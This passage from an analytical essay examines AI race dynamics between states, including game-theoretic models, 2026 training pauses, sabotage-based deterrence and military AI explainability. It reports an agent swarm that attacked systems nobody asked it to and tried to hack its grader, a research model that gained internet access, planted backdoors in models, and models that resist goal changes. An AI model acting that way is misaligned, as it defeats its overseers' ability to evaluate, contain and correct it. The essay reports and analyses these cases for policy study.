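If c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the two states end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a state whose rival keeps to the normal pace does best to do the same, because 60 beats 46. Restraint then becomes stable, and the general condition for it is:

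c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 16. But mutual acceleration also remains stable, so the states still have to coordinate to reach the better outcome. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the states would need ways to verify each other's pace.

Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. He says the RAND model describes a choice made before the race starts, while his own describes one made when the rival is already accelerating. The table supports this, and it also shows that the two models contradict each other less than they seem to. In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, the state gains 16 by accelerating however large c is, which is the same cancellation Tan describes. In the left-hand column c does matter, because mutual restraint avoids the danger altogether, a possibility Tan's model doesn't include. Which model applies depends on whether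 each government believes the other might hold back, and a bigger disaster discourages acceleration only if they believe this.

Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that advanced AI arrives and ends the game. A state then also cares about what it earns before AI arrives. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating would bring 6 in a single decision. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as a state earns at least 0.67 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating. If the chance is one in two, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as advanced AI gets closer. At present the interim returns probably favour accelerating anyway, since AI companies earn money by releasing better models sooner.

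In the RAND model, both states face the same costs and see the risks the same way, and unequal states are left to later work. But the model's condition suggests what a gap would do. If acceleration by the safer state costs everyone 10 and acceleration by the less safe one costs 30, the safer state no longer has reason to hold back, because 10 is less than 16. It then breaks a mutual slowdown that the other state would have kept. This is a kind of risk compensation, since the safer state accelerates because its acceleration does less harm.

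### Racing against a careless rival

A careful state may also become less careful once it sees that its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. They find that a careful state chooses a lower safety level against a careless rival than against another careful one.

Their formulas show how strong this effect can be. Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 6. If one state's safety level is 0.9, the other's best reply is about 0.73. The best reply falls to about 0.51 if the rival's level is 0.6, and to about 0.33 if it is 0.3. A less careful rival gives a state two reasons to make its own system less safe. The rival is harder to beat, and its victory would be more likely to end in disaster, which makes losing worse. The second reason is much like the saviour premium, except that here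 the state reduces its system's safety in order to win, rather than only hurrying to deploy a safe system.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat democracies as the careful states, reasoning that they try harder to limit casualties in war. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since the most and least careful developers in recent tests were both American. But the mechanism doesn't depend on it and applies to any two rivals that value safety differently.

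They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing state still tests its systems, and a test can go wrong. If the winner's safety level is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent when only the winner's level counts and 40 per cent when both count equally.

That assumes neither state changes its behaviour. But each state's care now protects it less, because the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster, so each takes less care. The earlier calculation, in which neither state knows even its own capability and capabilities range from 0 to 1, gave a 44 per cent chance of disaster. That rises to 69 per cent if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. In highly decisive races of this kind, the danger can approach its maximum even when the two states aren't very hostile.

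AI probably resembles the second case more than the first. Agents under development can already attack outside systems, so a developer can do damage without releasing its model. An advantage in alignment is therefore worth less than its owner thinks, because winning the race doesn't undo the damage done by the rival's experiments.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The arguments so far give the safer state only reasons to hurry. The main argument against hurrying is that a state which is well ahead has time to stop and make its AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in an influential essay of June 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", by which he meant that the United States could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment. Amodei made the same argument a year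 later in his essay on interpretability, where he had in mind a lead of one or two years.

Tan doesn't work out the decision to wait, but his formulas can show when a state would use its lead this way. In his model, equal periods of safety research remove equal fractions of the remaining risk, so a state that has cut its risk to 10 per cent would cut it to 1 per cent by working as long again. With the earlier numbers, deploying now is worth 20 to the state and deploying later is worth 74. But if the rival, at 0.7, deploys in the meantime, the state gets −150.

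The state will wait only if it thinks the chance of its rival going first is below about 24 per cent. If the rival's AI were as safe as its own, it would accept a chance of up to about 44 per cent. Adding a domination cost of 100 to the original case lowers the limit to 18 per cent. The argument is right that a lead makes waiting easier, because a surprise by the rival becomes less likely, but it omits that a state will want a longer lead before waiting the safer it believes its AI is compared with its rival's.

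Waiting may also invite the rival to race, as in Roussel and colleagues' outcome where the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't. Rendall and colleagues have further doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to use its strength to set up an international safety regime. They find it unclear how that would work, and it requires that China not respond with a preventive attack and that the American government want such a regime. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

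### What the companies did in 2026

The United States led China throughout 2026, so the year offers a first test of whether developers that are ahead use their lead time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down. One reason was that AI was speeding up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

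He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now expects that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

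Anthropic then delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed this at the end of November in a sequel to his September essay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

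Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The setback is so short because Anthropic postponed one stage of training while continuing the rest of its research. The delay may still have been useful for alignment and security, which the estimate doesn't measure. But a company's willingness to accept a setback of a few days is little evidence of whether it would accept one of a few months.

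Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training each leading model, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer one by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day rule by 126. Researchers lose little by waiting, because they can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

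None of this comes close to the year or two that Amodei said could make the difference. The harshest critic is the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, which he already thought too fast, and now thinks the offer is to slow down only to 85.

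Axios reported in August that OpenAI, too, was pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Tan predicts that accidents short of a catastrophe won't slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The events of 2026 go against that prediction if it is read strictly, since one accident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown and another led OpenAI to halt this work for 11 days. But the pauses were short, and the race continued after them.

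Employees of leading AI companies described this difficulty in July, when 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, but it gave no date.

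Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that one decision-maker can give up some of the American lead, but several companies hold that lead. Amodei estimates that they are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is longer than most published estimates, and only a few months ahead of each other. If Anthropic stopped for half a year, OpenAI or Google would pass it and the United States would hardly slow down. The government would have to slow all the companies at once to give up any of the national lead. The 60-day rule might then delay them by about four months. That is longer than the shortest estimates of the lead over China and about half of the longest, although China would lose some time as well, because part of its progress depends on American models.

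Lifland concludes that a lead of this size is too short. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has had. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, and expects that developers can build AI safely. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the American lead could provide much of that time, provided that someone can make all the companies wait, but if it takes many years, a lead can at most give the United States time to reach an agreement with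 China.

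## Judging whether the weaker side would attack or sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race may try to stop its rival by attacking it openly or secretly sabotaging its AI projects. James Fearon showed in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that states can fight even when they agree on all the facts, although a war leaves them less to share than a settlement would. Robert Powell developed the argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006).

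### Why a fully informed state may attack

Suppose that two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 15 from the war, so fighting is worth 35 to each. Splitting the benefits equally would give each 50. Next year, the leader will have powerful AI, and the laggard's chance of winning a war will drop to 10 per cent. The laggard would then expect to lose more from a war than it would gain, so the leader could stop sharing and the laggard would have to accept it. The most the leader can hand over before then is this year's 10, which is less than the 35 the laggard expects from fighting now, so the laggard attacks.

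The leader would promise to keep sharing, and might mean it, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it had the AI. Better information wouldn't solve this commitment problem, because neither state is mistaken about anything.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the laggard's chance of winning fell by five points a year for eight years, the leader could give up enough each year to keep war unattractive. If the whole drop came at once, peace would be possible only if the laggard's chance stayed above about 44 per cent. Rapid self-improvement in AI is therefore more dangerous in this respect than steady progress.

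In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished an army expansion planned for 1917. But states often don't attack a rival that is growing stronger. The Kennedy administration discussed attacking China's nuclear sites, but the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### What better alignment adds

A state deciding whether to attack has to ask what it would suffer if it did nothing. If the leader's AI works as intended, the leader may use it to dominate others. If it doesn't, it may cause a disaster or merely fail to be useful. When the rival counts domination and disaster as equally bad, at 100 each, its expected loss from waiting is:

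100 × [chance AI is aligned × chance leader abuses it + chance AI is misaligned × chance this causes a disaster]

The table shows two rivals with different fears. Either would lose 50 by attacking, so each attacks if it would lose more by waiting.

| Rival | Chance leader abuses aligned AI | Chance misaligned AI causes a disaster | Loss from waiting if AI has a 0.5 chance of being aligned | Loss if the chance is 0.9 |
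|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fears domination | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 56 |
| Mainly fears accidents | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60 | 44 |

As with the incentive to deploy first, the effect of the leader's progress on alignment depends on which outcome the rival fears more. Progress gives the rival a reason to attack if it mainly fears that the leader will control a superintelligence, and takes one away if it mainly fears that the leader will lose control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that another state's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether its makers keep or lose control of it. Better alignment removes only the danger from losing control.

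The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AI built by an American company. This doubt may protect the United States, because an AI that the US government can't direct would be a poor weapon. Convincing evidence that Washington could direct the AI would remove that protection.

### Deterrence by sabotage

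Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose turning the urge to attack into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state discourages bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks like one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply of AI chips.

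MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on the threat of retaliation after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does, so it could work even if the victim never found out who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states already have the means to do this. The largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The main trigger they propose is a "recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

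*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and the United States was far stronger than Iran or North Korea. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but not that a state would risk it against a nuclear-armed equal.

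Deterrence could also fail because the threatened punishment is too mild. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down and expose its intentions. Threats to respond in kind are similarly weak against a laggard, which Mueller compares to a chess player happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

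Interpretability could change which kinds of sabotage work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China might plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model during training, or claim to have done so, which would leave the United States unable to trust its own AI. A state with good interpretability tools could search for the planted behaviour and perhaps expose a false claim. Its rival would then have to give up or use cruder methods such as cutting power lines, which are more likely to start a war. Current tools offer only partial protection, since the teams that have used them to find a planted flaw knew one existed.

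### Whether rivals can see enough

A state can't sabotage a bid for dominance in time unless it notices the bid. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often get this wrong. For example, DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected.

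The opposite mistake is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might take this for a push towards superintelligence and attack. Both sides would have a reason to strike early, because each would know the other could make such a mistake. More spying wouldn't necessarily calm them, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory's progress can usually steal its research too.

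Other critics doubt that there would be a clear moment to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumption that states could spot a dangerous level of progress and still have time to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but regard it as a problem of the race itself, not of their proposal. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and would make fewer mistakes if they discussed their limits and allowed inspections. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also don't think red lines have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without defining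 "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

The fear would exist without MAIM, but a state that adopts MAIM will already have plans, and perhaps malicious software in place, so it could act more quickly on a mistaken report. The proposed talks and inspections would reduce this risk, but they require the rival's cooperation, while either state can prepare sabotage alone.

### When one side is easier to watch

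*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers deterrence by sabotage stable only if each side can see enough of the other and do enough damage. In a hypothetical race between an open state and a secretive one, one in ten advanced AI projects is a real bid for dominance. Each state sabotages a rival project if it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 20 per cent.

| | Project in the open state | Project in the secretive state |
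|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real bid sets off an alarm | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that a harmless project sets off an alarm | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that a project is a real bid after an alarm | 84% | 25% |
| Chance that it is a real bid without an alarm | 0.6% | 5% |

Both states act on their alarms, because 84 and 25 per cent are both above the threshold. The secretive state stops nearly all of the open state's real bids, while two in five of its own get through. But its harmless projects are ten times as likely to be sabotaged as the open state's. The open state makes most of the mistakes because it can't see its rival clearly.

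If each state instead required a 30 per cent chance that a project was a real bid before acting, the open state would ignore its alarms but the secretive state would still act on the alarms it received, so sabotage would hit only the open state. If the open state thought that missing a real bid was more than 18 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it would sabotage every advanced project in the secretive state, with or without an alarm.

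It isn't obvious which of these states is more like the United States. China publishes more of its best models, but a bid for dominance would probably rely on an unpublished one. Arnold thinks China can spy inside American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy inside Chinese ones, because American companies have been careless about security and an authoritarian government can watch its own citizens more closely. If so, the United States is more likely to act on a false alarm, and China is more likely to notice a real American bid.

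An open state has reasons both to become secretive and to stay open. In the example, secrecy raises a real bid's chance of escaping sabotage from 5 to 40 per cent, but it makes a harmless project look suspicious. If half of the real bids and a tenth of the harmless projects went secret, a rival that noticed the secrecy would raise its estimate that the project was a real bid from 10 to 36 per cent, which would be enough to provoke sabotage even before any alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that a state that fortifies its AI projects and refuses to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

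Harmless projects also need protection from thieves. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model partly to make the weights more secure, and a foreign government could read the same measures as preparation for a secret bid. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might recommend against the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could keep watching. This would be a lot to ask of a careful developer, since weaker security would also make it easier for a less careful one to steal its models. The visible side will therefore probably become more secretive as its AI becomes more valuable, even if it is only trying to prevent theft.

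### Whether a leader can promise restraint

The leader could try to persuade its rival that it won't abuse its power, instead of relying on threats. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

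Say that war costs each side 20, domination costs the rival 100, and an aggressive leader would gain 60 by dominating. The rival would like a signal that only a restrained leader would send. But an aggressive leader also wants to avoid an early attack, and has even more to gain by doing so, so it copies the signal and waits. The exception is an aggressive leader that would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use. Otherwise, a signal works only if it makes domination unprofitable even for an aggressive leader. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

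| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Works if breaking it costs at least 60 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making models follow their rules | None, because an aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | None, for the same reason |
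| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | AI chips kept in another country, which could seize them | Works if the leader would lose at least 60 |

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make even the useful signals doubtful. One is that power shifts, so a penalty that seems enormous today may be trivial to a state that AI has made rich and strong. That state might be able to take its chips back by force, and it might stop caring what other countries think of it.

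The other problem is that intentions can change. A restrained government may lose an election, or may become less restrained when it finds that no one can stop it. In the game, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. With these set at 20 and 100, the threshold is 20 per cent. A Chinese official who has seen the American presidency change hands a few times could easily put the chance higher.

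An attack is less likely if the rival is unsure whether the threat is real. It might see an even chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an even chance that the leader will get it, and an even chance that the leader would then abuse it. The overall risk would then be 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which the rival would attack, and a modest signal from the leader could help keep it there. The leader's promise not to abuse its advantage may not have to last forever either, because the rival might expect to catch up.

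A lead in alignment could remove some of this uncertainty. If the rival became sure that the leader would gain a decisive advantage and could direct its AI reliably, the risk would rise to 50 per cent. The leader would then have to make a far more convincing promise, even though its intentions hadn't changed.

### What a rule about sovereignty would have to prove

The sovereignty rule that Patell and Guest propose would go into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. At a minimum, the rule would be a public statement that a later government would have to break or remove. Developers could go further and try to build models that refuse to help subjugate another country even if their own government orders it. If every powerful American model refused, the United States could not use them to dominate anyone, and the commitment problem would largely disappear.

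A rival would need to believe several things before it relied on such a rule:

- The models it knows about would refuse, however the request was worded.
- The United States has no other powerful models hidden away.
- Nobody will retrain the models to remove the rule, which is cheap for anyone with the weights, or use them to build successors without it.
- The models won't produce inventions that the armed forces could use for the same purpose. A model that refuses to plan an invasion might still design a better drone engine.

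Interpretability bears mainly on the first point. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance of abuse without the rule and would attack if the chance were above 20 per cent. To refrain from attacking, it must be at least 60 per cent confident that the rule will hold. If we leave inventions aside and the other three points are independent, it could reach that by being about 84 per cent sure of each. Even if perfect interpretability made the rival certain that the known models would refuse, it would still attack if it were only 70 per cent sure about hidden models and 70 per cent sure about later changes, because its overall confidence would be 49 per cent.

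Nobody is close to proving even the first point. Circuit tracing can sometimes explain what a model has done, but a rival would need to know what the model would never do, even in response to prompts nobody had thought of. The rival would also have to check this for itself, and the access it needed could compromise the other side's security, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

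Such a rule might also make accidents more likely. Patell and Guest point out that a model which resists changes to one of its goals would be harder to correct if something else went wrong, and they warn that the same technique could lock in bad rules. For now, a clause on sovereignty could add a little to other forms of reassurance, but a frightened rival would be unwise to rely on it for its survival.

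The side with the better-aligned AI is better able to make the clause work, but the same skill would help it build a model that obeyed an order to attack. A rival therefore learns little about the leader's intentions from how well the leader can control its AI.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear power

Much of this danger depends on whether AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why such a shift in power could cause war, is one of the main sceptics. In his chapter for the Perry World House collection, he argues that AI is unlikely to allow a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

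A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. If an attacker faced 300 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent, at least one weapon would still have about a one-in-four chance of surviving. But a single fault in the command system could disable many weapons at once, so Fearon recommends isolating such systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

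Missile defence has a similar problem, because the other side can add decoys or deliver bombs another way. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance. That would preserve deterrence without making people feel much safer.

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a laggard with a secure nuclear force wouldn't become unable to defend its survival just because its rival built better AI, though it could still lose a conventional war over less vital territory.

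Leaders might attack if they believed a rival's AI would give it a decisive advantage, even if they were wrong. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that belief in such an advantage is a common reason for racing and also gives rivals a reason for preventive war. A government that publicly justifies its AI programme by promising dominance should therefore expect other governments to believe it.

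### How likely an attack is

Delaney gives one of the few numerical estimates. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks or sabotage. If it did so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of serious interference, and about a 25 per cent chance that China interferes and the United States backs down.

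These are one person's judgements, and the final figure would be 15 per cent if each were ten percentage points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. Delaney's 42 per cent covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of war. He expects the milder methods to be much more likely.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of published opinion on how likely attack or sabotage is, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In a 2025 article, Burdette's group considered six ways in which AI might start a major war and concluded that it probably wouldn't. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such attacks more or less tempting. This is probably more useful than a single probability,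 because nobody has yet attacked a rival to stop it from building advanced AI. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of a wider conflict with the United States.

An open Chinese attack on American data centres seems unlikely for now. It could lead to nuclear war, and if Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons protect it from the worst that American AI could do. China is also only months behind. Mueller suggests that it may be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy research that China hoped to steal. Quiet sabotage seems more plausible, because the United States might not be able to prove who did it and would be unlikely to start a war over a damaged training run.

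Russia may be more dangerous in this respect. It has a large nuclear arsenal but little prospect of catching up in AI, so it has less to lose from disrupting everyone else's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. An American government that looked only at the gap with China would miss this risk.

Some researchers would rather make attacks less rewarding than threaten more of them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which side is ahead. Spare computing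 capacity and the ability to rebuild quickly would make sabotage less worthwhile without making a rival much more afraid. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks would also help, because a state is more likely to risk sabotage if it thinks nobody can prove it was responsible.

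## Comparing armed forces that demand different levels of explanation

A gap in how well two states understand their own AI can matter long before anyone builds superintelligence, because armed forces already use AI to find targets and sort warnings. If one force fields only systems whose outputs its commanders can explain and approve, and its opponent fields faster but less well understood systems, the advantage depends mainly on how much time there is to decide and how hard each side tries to fool the other.

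### What the careful force gives up

Reading explanations and approving actions takes time. If an officer needs 30 seconds to see why a system has classed an aircraft or drone as hostile and to approve a response, four officers can deal with 80 in ten minutes. If 100 approach in that time, 20 get no decision. Suppose the officers decide correctly on 95 per cent of those they deal with, and a force that lets its system decide alone is correct on 85 per cent of all 100. The officers then make 76 correct decisions, compared with 85 for the system acting alone.

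According to the American think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars imagine a future battlefield "singularity" and some Americans imagine "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to control.

The force that demands more explanation would also have fewer systems to choose from. If it insisted on a full explanation of every output, it could hardly use large language models, since even their developers can trace only some of what the models do. In practice it would have to accept partial explanations, such as which sensor readings led to an alert.

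Commanders can reduce the delay by authorising a defensive system in advance for a particular area, period and type of target, then letting it fire without further approval. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles in this way for decades. CNAS (2022) observes that nuclear command in both the United States and China still requires a human decision, while some shipboard defences don't. The careful force is therefore at the greatest disadvantage in tasks such as choosing targets for air strikes, where speed helps but mistakes can kill many civilians.

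### What the careful force gains

A force that understands its systems should have fewer accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the system's software. The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew might have held fire if they could have seen why it did so.

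A clear display of accurate information is also little help if frightened people see what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

The careful force should also be harder to deceive. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, Russia and Ukraine use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signal and heat of real equipment, and AI will probably make such tricks more sophisticated, for instance by putting fake images into a satellite feed. Engineers who know which features lead a system to identify a tank can build test decoys with those features and fix the weakness before an enemy finds it.

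In the ten-minute example, suppose deception lowers the careful force's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent and the fast force's from 85 to 70. The careful force then makes 72 correct decisions and the fast force 70, even though the careful force still ignores 20 objects.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that the United States may put itself at a disadvantage against China by lowering its safety standards to adopt AI faster, because adversaries could exploit the flaws. The argument is plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to test it, such as how often military systems fail and how much slower the safer ones are.

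### Whether explanations improve decisions

The careful force's advantage depends partly on whether officers can use explanations to tell good advice from bad. In civilian experiments, people often can't.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that drew on several kinds of data, with and without written explanations. People followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6 per cent of the time) than without (69.9 per cent). They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations improved decisions overall, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise bad advice.

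If we take both differences at face value, explanations help as long as the AI is right more than about a third of the time. Most useful systems easily meet that standard in peacetime, but in war an enemy will try to make the AI wrong when it matters most.

The effect of an AI's explanation can depend on the user's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3 per cent of the time and experienced people 36.9 per cent. Bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0 per cent of the time, so novices and experts may need different displays.

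*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they considered advice on staff rotas. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at that and less at the rota, but they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident. They seem to have treated the explanation as reassurance instead of checking it, and an officer who did the same would spend less time looking at the radar.

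Explanations can help people reject an AI's wrong answers if they make the answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

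*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes replacing advice with a rule that combines separate judgments from the person and the AI, which improves accuracy. A warning centre could adapt this by having an officer assess the radar data before seeing the AI's conclusion.

Hardly any of this research involves soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is an exception. It compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries on a hypothetical targeting task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The public's answers come from an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), who found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. A short training course could therefore make officers worse at judging an AI's advice.

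### What the American and Chinese rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot or explain each output.

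American policy has since moved towards speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

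Some in Congress want firmer limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers a July attempt to set them. But Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

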